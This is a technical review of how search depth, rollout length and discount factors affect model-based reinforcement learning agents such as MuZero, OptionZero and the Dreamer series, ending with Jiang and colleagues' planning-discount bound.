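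During most of a game, no simulation reaches the end, so all the predicted rewards are zero and the backup equation reduces to G₀ = V(s_l), apart from sign changes for the opponent's turns. The search therefore compares only value estimates. When a simulation does reach the end, MuZero still uses the network's value, whereas AlphaZero gets the true result from its simulator.

In Go, γ^l is 1 at every depth l, so a deeper search neither gives the final result more weight nor shrinks errors in the value estimate through discounting. It helps if later positions are easier to judge than earlier ones, or if the search finds a better reply than the current policy would. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on Go in which an improved planning method performed strongly with only two or four simulations. A tree with two simulations is at most two moves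 deep, but the value estimates at its leaves still predict the result at the end of the game.

Undiscounted planning also works outside board games when episodes are sure to end. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) adapts MuZero to branch-and-bound, a method that finds optimal solutions to problems such as scheduling by splitting them into ever smaller subproblems. The agent receives −1 for each step until the problem is solved, and γ = 1, so the return is minus the number of steps. A discount would shrink the difference between short and long runs. At γ = 0.997, the returns for runs of 1,000 and 2,000 steps would be −317 and −333, a difference of only 5% even though the second run takes twice as long.

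### What longer search added in 2019

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much a trained MuZero gains from more simulations. In Go, they trained the networks with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and then allowed searches of up to 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer. Playing strength kept rising, and MuZero with its learned model matched AlphaZero, which searched with a perfect model.

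Across the Atari games, extra simulations helped much less. The average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and fell a little. A single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior, already gave good results.

The researchers suggest that the model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. That would explain a plateau, since extra simulations in an inaccurate model add little. But the policy may also have already learned most of what the search could add, which would fit the good results from a single simulation. The two settings also differ in discount factor, type of game, number of simulations in training and value target, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

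Search during training made a bigger difference. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, agents that trained with more simulations per move learned faster and reached higher scores, although all were tested with 50 simulations. Even six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy. A version of MuZero with a model-free training objective and no search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

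### How much depth the search needs

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took MuZero apart to find out where its search helps. They used eight tasks:

- the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Hero*;
- Minipacman, a small version of *Ms. Pac-Man* with changeable mazes;
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one wrong push can make a solution impossible;
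- Go on a 9×9 board;
- three simulated bodies to control: Acrobot (a double pendulum to swing upright), Cheetah and Humanoid.

The first experiment compared five versions of the agent. Each version's result is the median of its task scores, which are scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step lookahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
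| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Policy targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and actions in the test (full MuZero) | 100% |

Most of the benefit came during training, where the search gave the policy better targets to imitate and led the agent to more useful experience. Search depth doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the 46.7% version's model trained on one-step predictions, while all the others trained on five-step predictions.

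Results differed widely between tasks, which the medians do not show. Without search at test time, the agent kept 100% of its score in *Hero* and 95% in Cheetah, but only 56% in Go and 33% in Acrobot. In Sokoban, an agent that used deep search only to choose its training actions learned nothing, while one that used it only for policy targets reached 69%.

In their second experiment, Hamrick and colleagues limited tree depth during training to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, and kept the number of simulations the same. They then tested the resulting policy prior without search. The limit made little difference in most tasks, and a depth of two gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

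Search depth affected scores in five of the eight tasks. In Go, scores almost always rose as the depth limit increased, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between depth and score (1 would mean that every increase in depth went with a higher score). The correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 in Sokoban, Acrobot and *Ms. Pac-Man*. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper trees made the policy worse. The other three tasks showed no reliable trend.

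The agent with a two-step tree played Go reasonably well, which fits the weight formula, in which the value estimate brings in later rewards at any rollout depth. If tree depth limited foresight, the agent would ignore everything after the second step and could hardly play Go. However, training didn't depend on short trees alone. The value targets for Go averaged over returns of many lengths, and those for the other seven tasks contained 10 to 50 real rewards, depending on the task.

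### What a fixed discount leaves open

Hamrick and colleagues used a fixed discount factor γ for each task. They set it to 0.97 for Minipacman, 0.99 for Sokoban, and 0.995 for the Atari games and the three control tasks, which correspond to discount horizons of 33, 100 and 200 steps. For Go they set γ to −1 because one network plays both sides, and the minus sign turns a good position for the opponent into a bad one for the player to move. The size of the final result doesn't shrink with distance, so Go is effectively undiscounted.

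They did not vary γ within any task, and neither did Schrittwieser and colleagues. Both sets of experiments therefore measure the effect of deeper or longer search at a fixed discount horizon. They can't show how the score would change with a longer or shorter horizon, or whether the best tree depth depends on γ.

Comparing the tasks doesn't show whether a short discount horizon makes deep search pointless. Minipacman had the lowest discount factor and was the task in which deep trees did the most harm, but it also has ghosts that move at random, which MuZero's deterministic model can't predict exactly, and it ran with only 10 simulations per decision. Any of these could be the cause. A proper test would train agents on the same task at several depths and discount factors, and score them all under one evaluation discount.

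The scores don't measure the effective horizon, because an agent could get a high total score in *Ms. Pac-Man* by reacting well to the next few seconds. To find the horizon, a researcher would have to move a reward further away, or change its size, and see when the agent's choice changes.

### Search in the wrong places

Hamrick and colleagues also varied how much search trained agents used at test time, on every task except Go. The normal amount of search beat no search by 7.4 percentage points. Increasing the search to 625 simulations lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because model errors built up along the longer simulations.

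The learned model was not the only weak part. When the researchers replaced it with the real simulator, the median score at 25 to 625 simulations was only about two points above the baseline. *Ms. Pac-Man* was an exception, with more than twice the score after 625 simulations, but the simulator contains information that the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

The researchers then replaced the tree search with *breadth-first search*, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. It ignores the policy prior and picks the action that leads to the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when the agent used the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations let the agent look at each possible next state and choose the one with the best value. With exact values the agent would play perfectly,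 but it did far worse than if it had followed its policy prior.

Since the simulator makes no mistakes, the errors must come from the value network. Hamrick and colleagues think its estimates are poor for states that the policy rarely visits. Breadth-first search visits those states by design, and when it picks the highest value, it tends to pick an overestimate. Normal tree search mostly avoids them, because actions with a low prior get few visits.

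He and colleagues found a similar weakness in the learned model. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. They then fed sequences of actions into the trained models and compared the predicted discounted rewards with the real ones. For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training.

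The researchers tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to carry them out. Prediction errors were larger for less likely sequences, because the dynamics function learns only from actions that the agent took.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave poor predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can improve a policy, because a deeper search won't find a better policy if the model wrongly predicts that it earns little. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, perhaps because five steps are too few for two policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

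To see what the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search. Each simulation instead continued with random actions in the model, up to a total of 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in *Breakout*. They compared searches with and without the policy prior:

- Without the prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search in the true environment.
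- With the prior, search in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though far less than search in the true environment did. In *Breakout* it did not beat the prior.

In Cart Pole, simulated sequences guided by the prior contained smaller prediction errors than those that were not. The prior therefore saves simulations and also keeps the search among actions covered by the model's training data.

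The two studies reach different conclusions about which part of MuZero is at fault, but they tested different parts. Hamrick and colleagues tested the value network by supplying perfect transitions, while He and colleagues tested the model by removing the value network. Both parts are least reliable for actions the agent seldom takes. He and colleagues also speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent policies and values, rather than by supporting search. This is harder to accept for Go, where longer search brought large gains. Their evidence comes from three fairly simple tasks without randomness, and they ended each simulation with random actions, which is a weaker method than MuZero's own.

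These errors also affect the weight of distant rewards in a way that raising γ doesn't correct. The value network may be accurate after the agent's usual actions but wrong after an unusual one. A reward 200 steps away then has about the right influence when the agent compares two usual actions, but not when one of them is unusual.

In Minipacman, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some from the same generator and some with a different, hand-made layout. With the learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores still stopped improving before 3,125 simulations. No amount of search brought scores close to those of agents trained on the test mazes. A better model couldn't make up for a value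 network and a policy that did not suit the new maze.

### Deeper trees from longer steps

Huang and colleagues made the search deeper without adding simulations. Their agent, OptionZero, is a version of MuZero that can simulate a fixed sequence of actions, called an *option*, in one step. For each state, an extra network output gives one option, the longest sequence that the policy would follow with a probability above one half. If every action has a probability of 0.8, three in a row have a probability of 0.51 and four have 0.41, so the option contains three actions. The dynamics function then predicts the state at the end of the option and the total discounted reward along the way, without computing the states in between.

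OptionZero's backup equation still discounts once per action, so its options deepen the search tree without changing the weight of a distant reward. If a simulation reaches a state through two six-step options, OptionZero multiplies the value estimate there by γ¹², which is 0.965 at γ = 0.997. A planner that discounted once per option would use γ² = 0.994, and its discount horizon could grow from 333 actions to about 2,000.

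| Longest option allowed | Average tree depth | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 action (ordinary MuZero) | 14.5 | 923% | 328% |
| 3 actions | 20.7 | 1,054% | 392% |
| 6 actions | 24.9 | 1,026% | 330% |

These scores are from the 26 Atari games, scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. Options of up to three actions raised the mean by 132 percentage points, to about 14% above MuZero's, and raised scores in 20 games. Options of up to six actions made the trees deeper still, but the mean fell slightly and the median dropped almost to MuZero's level. In *Bank Heist*, each increase in option length lowered the score. Huang and colleagues suspect that the dynamics function has trouble learning so many different sequences.

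The improvement need not come from deeper search. In *Hero*, as the options grew longer, the average tree depth fell from 22.3 steps to 17.1 and then 12.2, while the score rose from 13,568 to 19,073 and then 19,919. OptionZero also carries out whole options in the game without planning again after each action, which changes the experience it learns from. About three-quarters of its options repeated a single action, so part of the gain may come from committing to an action for longer.

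Two papers from 2026 vary the amount of search with the situation. *Discovering Lattice Reduction Strategies via Self-Play* (2026) applies tree search to the mathematical problem of finding short vectors that describe a regular grid of points. Its search measures how undecided the policy is in each state. Where one move clearly dominates, a single simulation follows the forced sequence and expands the tree further down, which saves computation for states where the choice is less clear. OptionZero similarly searches deeper when the policy is confident. The lattice reduction paper also notes that MuZero and its more data-efficient descendant EfficientZero keep the standard expansion during search, however many steps they unroll in training.

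*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studies environments that keep changing while the agent plans. The agent learns how much time to spend on each decision and commits to a few actions to take while it searches. The search has to start from the state those actions will lead to, so the agent simulates them first. This requires a perfect simulator, so the method builds on AlphaZero. With MuZero's learned model, errors from simulating the committed actions would be in the root of the tree before the search began.

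## Imagined rollouts, critic and discount in Dreamer

Dreamer simulates only during training, unlike MuZero, which simulates before every move. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks without retuning it for each one. They used the same rollout depth and discount factor for Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft.

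### How DreamerV3 learns

The agent has a world model, a critic that estimates values, and an *actor*, which is the policy network. It stores its experience as it plays and trains all three on samples from that store.

Dreamer's world model trains on batches of 16 recorded sequences, each 64 steps long. At every step, an encoder turns the observation into a set of discrete codes, and a recurrent network updates a summary of the past. The codes and the summary together form the state. The model learns to predict the codes from the summary, without using the current observation. From the full state, it predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and it reconstructs the observation. Because the encoder supplies the real observation at every step, this training tests the model's predictions only one step ahead.

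The sequence length of 64 is the amount of recorded experience the model processes at a time, not a planning horizon. The agent also stores its recurrent summaries, so its memory at the start of a sequence can include earlier events.

Each imagined rollout starts from a state in the recorded sequences. The actor picks an action, the model predicts what follows, and the cycle repeats for 15 steps. Hafner and colleagues give the rollout length as 16 in the text and 15 in their list of settings, perhaps because 16 states have 15 steps between them. Besides the reward, the model predicts a *continuation flag* c, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends.

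**The target.** The agent computes the λ-return for each state in the rollout, working backwards from the end:

R_t = r_t + γ · c_t · [ (1−λ) · V(s_(t+1)) + λ · R_(t+1) ]

At the last state, R is simply the critic's estimate V. Suppose γ = 0.997, λ = 0.95, the reward is 1, the critic values the next state at 10, and the λ-return there is 12. The bracket is 0.5 + 11.4 = 11.9, so the target is 12.86. If the flag is 0, the target is 1. (The DreamerV3 paper prints the current state's value in the bracket. The form above, with the next state's value, is the one that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, give for DreamerV2.)

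The flag works like a second discount factor, and errors in it can shorten the agent's horizon. If the model predicts a 99% chance of continuing at steps where the episode never ends, that 0.99 multiplies with γ = 0.997 to give an effective discount of 0.987. The discount horizon drops from 333 steps to 77, even though γ itself is unchanged.

The critic moves its estimate for each state in the rollout towards R_t. Its output starts at zero for every state, so early in training the agent learns only from rewards that its rollouts reach.

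Training makes the actor more likely to choose an action if its λ-return was higher than the critic's estimate for the state, and less likely if it was lower. When returns in a batch vary widely, the agent first divides them by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles. It never scales up small differences, whereas MuZero's search does. The actor also gets a small bonus for randomness, with a coefficient of 0.0003, to keep it exploring.

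That bonus limits how distant a reward can be and still affect the actor. If one action in a single state leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, then without scaling, the actor's best odds in favour of the first action are e^(w/0.0003), where w is the reward's weight. At a delay of 2,700 steps, w is 0.0003 and the odds are 2.7 to 1. At 5,000 steps, the actor chooses the two actions almost equally often, even with a perfect critic.

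The limit comes sooner if the action only brings the reward one step closer. Each step of delay reduces the reward's weight by 0.3%, and when the reward is 766 steps away, this is an absolute difference of only 0.0003. In practice, errors in the critic probably hide the difference at much shorter distances.

### Acting without search

To choose an action in the real environment, the agent encodes the latest observation, updates its recurrent state and samples from the actor. It uses the world model to summarise past observations but does not roll it forward to predict future states. The rollout depth H therefore matters only during training, and raising it from 15 to 50 afterwards would not change the agent's behaviour. By contrast, giving a trained MuZero more simulations can change its moves.

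Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3, which acts without search, beat MuZero overall on 57 Atari games with much less computation. Both agents use γ = 0.997. MuZero scored higher in *Ms. Pac-Man*, with 51,310 to DreamerV3's 24,079, but scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DreamerV3 scored 1,852. The agents differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of search.

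### How much of the target comes from the critic

DreamerV3 uses H = 15, λ = 0.95 and a discount horizon of 333 steps. If every step gives a reward of 1, the return from any state is 333.3, and an exact critic predicts this value. A reward at delay d has a direct weight of γ^d · λ^d in the λ-return, and these weights sum to 10.5 over 15 steps. Predicted rewards therefore contribute 3.2% of the target, and the critic contributes the other 96.8%.

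This figure is for the first state of a rollout. Later states have fewer simulated steps ahead of them, so the critic's share rises, reaching 99.7% for the last state before the end. The average over all 15 states is 98.1%.

The critic thus learns largely from its own estimates, which can make training unstable. To counter this, the agent keeps a slowly moving average of the critic's past parameters and penalises the critic when its predictions differ from those made with the averaged parameters.

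### Settings across the Dreamer family

DreamerV1 learned to control simulated bodies from images, and DreamerV2 learned to play Atari games. IRIS used DreamerV2's learning objectives for the actor and critic, but with a transformer as the world model. Dreamer 4, the latest in the table, learned to play Minecraft from recordings (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

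| Agent | Rollout depth (H) | Discount factor (γ) | Discount horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV1 (2019) | 15 | 0.99 | 100 steps |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | 15 | 0.995 or 0.999 | 200 or 1,000 steps |
| IRIS (2022) | 20 | 0.995 | 200 steps |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 15 | 0.997 | 333 steps |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | – | 0.997 | 333 steps |

The first four all use λ = 0.95. DreamerV1's depth is for continuous control. The agent uses a shorter depth of 10 for Atari and the 3D game levels of DeepMind Lab because those tasks are more complex.

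The table lists two discount factors for DreamerV2 because the paper is inconsistent, giving 0.999 in the text and 0.995 in the list of settings. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 37% with a discount of 0.999 and 0.7% with 0.995. For new tasks, Hafner and colleagues recommend trying both 0.99 and 0.999.

They also found that shortening the discount horizon, by lowering γ from its usual setting to 0.99, raised DreamerV2's undiscounted score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, even though rewards in that game are rare and far apart. They suggest that the lower discount may have stabilised value learning. If so, the agent gained more from a steadier critic than it lost by giving distant rewards less weight.

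### Model error inside the critic

MuZero's value targets for Atari contain ten rewards from the game itself, whereas in DreamerV1, DreamerV2 and IRIS the world model predicts every reward in the critic's target and every state after the first. If the world model is wrong, the critic learns the wrong values, and new rollouts from the same model repeat the error. Only further training of the world model can correct it.

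Small reward errors in the world model can add up to a large error in the critic. Suppose the model overestimates the reward by 0.01 at every step in one part of a game. If the agent stays there, the critic overrates those states by an amount that grows with the discount factor, up to 1 point at γ = 0.99 and up to 3.3 points at γ = 0.997. Limiting rollouts to 15 steps doesn't prevent this, because each target contains a critic estimate that already includes the error from earlier targets.

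IRIS gives a rough idea of how much a better model can help. It compresses each frame into 16 codes, which in the game *Alien* often erased the player or misplaced rewards. When Micheli and colleagues retrained the agent with 64 codes per frame on three games, its score rose by 36% in *Alien*, 121% in *Asterix* and 432% in *Bank Heist*. Better value targets may not fully explain these gains, since the policy also takes the compressed frames as input when it acts.

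DreamerV3 also trains the critic on real rewards. An imagined rollout starts from each recorded state in the batch and gives an imagined return for that state. The agent then computes a second λ-return along the recorded sequence from the real rewards, using the imagined returns as value estimates. The critic's loss on these second targets has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for its loss on the imagined returns. Hafner and colleagues added the second loss for environments in which rewards are hard to predict.

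Suppose the last move of an episode earns a reward of 1 that the world model has failed to learn. The imagined target for the state before that move is 0, and the recorded target is 1. If the critic trains on both equally often, it settles at 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. This is too low, but it is above 0, so rollouts that end near the reward can pass some value back to earlier states.

The correction has other limits. If rewards are steady, real rewards make up about 5.5% of the target for the first state of a 64-step sequence, and imagined returns make up the rest. The recorded actions may also be worse than those the actor would choose now, which would cause the bias that Xu and colleagues described. With λ = 0.95, a target follows the recorded actions for only about 19 steps on average, which should keep that bias moderate.

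### Varying the depth with and without a critic

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV1 with different rollout depths. The full agent, which uses a critic, was less sensitive to depth than the version trained on simulated rewards alone, and it performed well even with short rollouts. They also compared it with PlaNet, which searches for a good action sequence before each move and counts only the rewards within that sequence.

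At a depth of 20, the full agent beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 control tasks and tied on the other four. Without a critic, the agents did well only on tasks that reward quick reactions, such as the two-legged walker, and failed on tasks where the reward for an action comes later, such as the double pendulum and the one-legged hopper.

The paper's main comparison with PlaNet fits this pattern. On the walker walking task, PlaNet scored 945 out of 1,000 and DreamerV1 scored 962. On the pendulum swing-up task, which takes several swings before any reward arrives, PlaNet scored 3 and DreamerV1 scored 833. But PlaNet lacks a learned policy as well as a critic, so comparing DreamerV1 with the version that differs only in how it scores a rollout gives better evidence for the critic.

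The result may not carry over fully to DreamerV3, because its actor learns differently from DreamerV1's. DreamerV1 calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted return by tracing the effect through every later step of the world model. Deeper rollouts make this calculation longer, so errors can distort it more. DreamerV3's actor learns from the value of the return alone, without this calculation.

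### Rollout depth in robot air hockey

In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) tested DreamerV3 with three rollout depths and found that the deepest worked best. The task came from a competition in which two simulated robot arms, controlled at 50 commands a second, play each other. The agent was rewarded only by gaining 2/3 of a point for scoring a goal, losing 1 point for conceding one, and losing 1/3 of a point for leaving the puck too long on its own side.

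Orsula trained agents with depths of 10, 25 and 50, then had each pair play 20 matches of 15 minutes. The average scores were:

- depth 50 against depth 25: 3.9 to 2.0
- depth 50 against depth 10: 3.6 to 1.8
- depth 25 against depth 10: 4.3 to 3.7

Training was also steadier with deeper rollouts, but they used more memory. At a depth of 50, training filled the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

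Rollout depth mattered even though the critic estimates the rewards that come after the rollout. Orsula kept most of DreamerV3's default settings, which would put the discount horizon at 333 steps, or 6.7 seconds. At that discount, a goal two seconds away has a weight of 74% at all three depths, so the deeper rollouts can't have helped by giving later goals more weight.

Longer imagined rollouts could have helped by spreading reward information faster, but the λ-return limits this effect. With λ = 0.95, it puts much of its weight on returns that bootstrap early, however long the rollout is.

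| Rollout depth | Time simulated | Average steps before bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 8.0 |
| 25 | 0.5 seconds | 14.5 |
| 50 | 1 second | 18.5 |

Raising the depth from 10 to 25 adds 6.5 steps to the average, while raising it from 25 to 50 adds only 4. If faster spreading were the main cause, the first increase should have brought the larger gain in the matches. Instead, the second increase did, and the depth-25 agent did no better against the depth-50 agent than the depth-10 agent did.

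Orsula chose 50 steps to give the agent time to learn the direct consequences of its actions. A fifth of a second after the agent hits the puck, it may still be on its way to the goal, and the critic has to predict from the puck's position and speed whether it will go in. After a full second the outcome is often clear, so the longer rollout makes the critic's prediction easier, as in the earlier example of the ball and the paddle.

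The amount of simulated experience may matter just as much. With the same number of rollouts, a depth of 50 gives the actor and critic five times as many simulated states per update as a depth of 10. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving the depth-10 agent five times as many rollouts. The results could also be due to chance. Orsula calls them preliminary and reports no repeated training runs, and agents trained against copies of themselves can turn out quite differently between runs.

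Longer rollouts don't replace varied real experience. An agent trained only against the organisers' standard opponent beat that opponent 14.5 to 0.1, but lost 0.7 to 14.3 to one that had practised against many versions of itself. The world model can only imitate opponents like those in its data, so the critic's values hold only for games against such opponents. The randomness of imagined play therefore didn't prepare the agent for new opponents, as Orsula had hoped it would.

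### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player must first gather wood, then make a series of tools and dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps at 20 steps a second. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect a diamond without human examples or a staged curriculum. Its imagined rollouts cover three-quarters of a second and its discount horizon is 17 seconds, both far shorter than the task.

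At γ = 0.997, the reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³², so it can't influence the agent's first actions. The agent reaches the diamond because each of 12 items along the way, including the diamond, gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent obtains it in an episode.

Five of the items are wooden (a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table and a pickaxe). Three are stone (cobblestone, a pickaxe and a furnace), three are iron (ore, an ingot and a pickaxe), and the last is the diamond.

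The agent also receives a reward of -0.01 for each heart of health it loses and +0.01 for each it recovers. An episode ends when the player dies or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes).

With these rewards, the agent only has to pursue the next item or two. If the 12 items were evenly spaced over 24,000 steps, they would be 2,000 steps apart, and the next reward would be discounted to 0.25% of its value. The real gaps are uneven, and the early ones can be short because making an item from materials in hand takes a single action in this version of the game. The agent also doesn't need to remember a plan, because its observations include its inventory and the largest amount of each item it has held, which show its progress.

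The behaviour therefore lasts much longer than the span over which rewards shape it. The agent still needs some foresight. For example, only the first iron ingot gives a reward, but an iron pickaxe requires three. The agent collects the second and third because of a reward that comes later, perhaps by only seconds or minutes. To show that the diamond itself shaped an early choice, a researcher would have to remove the intermediate rewards or offer a choice in which giving up an early item makes the diamond more likely.

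DreamerV3 was unreliable in the last stages. All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. Their average return was 9.1, compared with 5.1 for PPO, a standard algorithm without a world model. PPO used the same γ and λ, so those two settings don't explain DreamerV3's advantage.

### What Dreamer 4 changes

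Dreamer 4 learned the diamond task from 2,541 hours of recorded human play with mouse and keyboard, without playing the game itself. It first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved its policy in imagined rollouts. It found a diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute test episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. DreamerV3's 0.4% diamond rate isn't directly comparable because its episodes were half as long and its controls were simpler.

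This success is even weaker evidence of long-range foresight. Hafner and colleagues split the job into tasks, each with its own reward for completion, and during the test the agent received a fixed sequence of prompts specifying which task to do next. The critic's estimates depend on the current task, so they need to extend only as far as that task's reward. The agent had also learned long stretches of sensible behaviour by imitation before any reward was used. The imagined rollouts then raised the success rate, especially for the harder items, and made the agent faster. A discount factor below 1 should create an incentive to hurry when the reward comes only at the end of a task.

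Dreamer 4 also changes the actor update to use only the sign of the difference between the λ-return and the critic's estimate. A reward with a weight of 0.001 can then affect the actor as much as one with a weight of 0.9, if it determines the sign. This removes much of the disadvantage of distant rewards, but it also lets an equally small error in the critic have the same effect. A penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour limits the damage from such errors.

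The world model can run for much longer than 15 steps. To test it, people used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside the simulation, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, many of which take hundreds of actions. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model that the researchers tested. The model's weak point is its memory, which covers only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, less than the agent's discount horizon of 17 seconds. A chest that has been out of view for more than 9.6 seconds may have changed or vanished when the player turns back.

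## Why planning with a smaller discount factor can help when data are scarce

MuZero and DreamerV3 train with γ = 0.997, although researchers judge them by undiscounted scores. Keeping the planning discount below the evaluation discount makes value learning more stable. It can also protect an agent from errors in its world model, especially when data are scarce.

Suppose an agent has to choose once between two actions, "safe" and "risky". Safe gives a reward of 1 now and 0.5 on every later step. Risky gives no reward now, but it has a 0.3 probability of leading to a state that gives 1 on every later step. Otherwise it leads to a state that gives nothing. At an evaluation discount of 0.99, the weights of all later steps add up to 99, so the value of safe is 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5 and the value of risky is 0.3 × 99 = 29.7.

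The agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the risky action's probability of success from two tries. There is a 9% chance that both tries succeed, in which case its model predicts success every time. If it plans with γ = 0.99, it values risky at 99, chooses it and loses 20.8 points. If it plans with γ = 0.4, the weights of all later steps add up to only 0.67. It values risky at 0.67 and safe at 1.33, so it correctly chooses safe despite its wrong model.

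The small planning discount hurts the agent if the true probability of success is 0.9. Risky is then worth 89.1, but an agent with γ = 0.4 chooses safe however much data it has. An agent with γ = 0.99 chooses risky whenever both tries succeed, which happens 81% of the time. A small planning discount makes the agent ignore distant gains, whether they are real or due to model error.

### Planning loss

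Jiang and colleagues measure this trade-off with the *planning loss*. Let π* be the best policy in the true environment under the evaluation discount, and let π_γ be the policy that is best in the learned model under the planning discount γ. Then

planning loss = max over states s of [ V(s; π*) − V(s; π_γ) ]

Both values are measured in the true environment with the evaluation discount. The *optimal planning discount* is the γ between 0 and the evaluation discount that minimizes this loss. If the model is exact, planning with the evaluation discount gives zero loss, and the only reason to use a smaller γ is to save computation. If the model contains errors, a smaller γ may reduce the loss. Often a range of γ values is equally good, because a small change in γ need not change the policy.

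### A larger discount factor lets in more policies

Jiang and colleagues argue that a low γ helps because it protects against *overfitting*, in which a learner fits accidental features of a small data set. In their account, the planner tries out policies in the learned model and keeps the one that scores best. The more policies it can choose from, the more likely one is to score well by accident.

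Their Theorem 1 shows how γ controls the number of policies in the running. Fix the states, the actions and the rewards, and let the transition probabilities be anything at all. Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal under γ for at least one choice of those probabilities. The theorem has three parts:

- At γ = 0, the set contains exactly one policy, as long as each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
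- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The exception is a problem in which every state offers the highest reward.

With 10 states and two actions, this means at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. In the example of the safe and risky actions, the later steps have a total weight below 1 when γ is below 0.5. The risky action then cannot make up for the immediate reward it gives up, whatever the transition probabilities are, so policies that choose it enter the set only when γ reaches 0.5.

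The proof of the second part uses self-loops, which are transitions from a state back to itself. If a policy is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.5, we can construct another environment in which it is optimal at γ = 0.9 by making every action in the original fail with probability 8/9. A failed action gives its usual reward but leaves the agent where it is, so the agent collects each reward nine times on average before it moves on.

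At γ = 0.9, those repeated rewards add up to five times the single reward after discounting, and the average discount between one successful move and the next is 0.5. Every policy is therefore worth exactly five times its value in the original environment at γ = 0.5, so the same policy is optimal in both. For any γ and a larger γ′, the failure probability that gives this equivalence is (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ).

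For the third part, Jiang and colleagues take almost any policy and build an environment around it. The policy's actions lead to the state with the highest reward, all other actions lead to a worse state, and the agent stays permanently in whichever of the two it reaches. If γ is high enough, this permanent difference outweighs any immediate gain, so the chosen policy is optimal. The exponent contains "−2" because the construction fixes the action in the two final states.

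Counting policies in this way works only if the rewards are known, because if the rewards could vary too, any policy could be optimal at any γ. For unknown rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of functions can match random noise. They did not prove that this measure rises with γ, but it rose on average across 10,000 random problems.

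### What the bound gives in numbers

Theorem 2 puts a limit on the planning loss. It requires that the agent knows the rewards, that they lie between 0 and R_max, and that the model is built from n samples of every state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √[ ln(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / (2n) ]

where γ_eval is the evaluation discount and |Π_γ| is the number of policies in the set.

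The term before the plus sign is the loss from shortsighted planning. It equals R_max times the difference between the two discount horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ), so it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval and doesn't depend on the amount of data.

The term after the plus sign is the loss from model error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data, halving when the amount of data quadruples. The factor of 2 appears because the planner can undervalue the best policy and also overvalue the one it picks. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects the size of the values the model averages over, and the other arises because the same error can recur at every step.

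The table gives the bound, in units of R_max, for a problem with 10 states, two actions, an evaluation discount of 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The number of policies is fixed at its maximum of 1,024.

| Planning discount | Cost of shortsightedness | Cost of model error, n = 20 | Bound, n = 20 | Bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1.2 | 100.2 | 99.1 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 4.7 | 102.7 | 98.2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 116.7 | 206.7 | 95.2 |
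| 0.99 | 0 | 11,669 | 11,669 | 522 |

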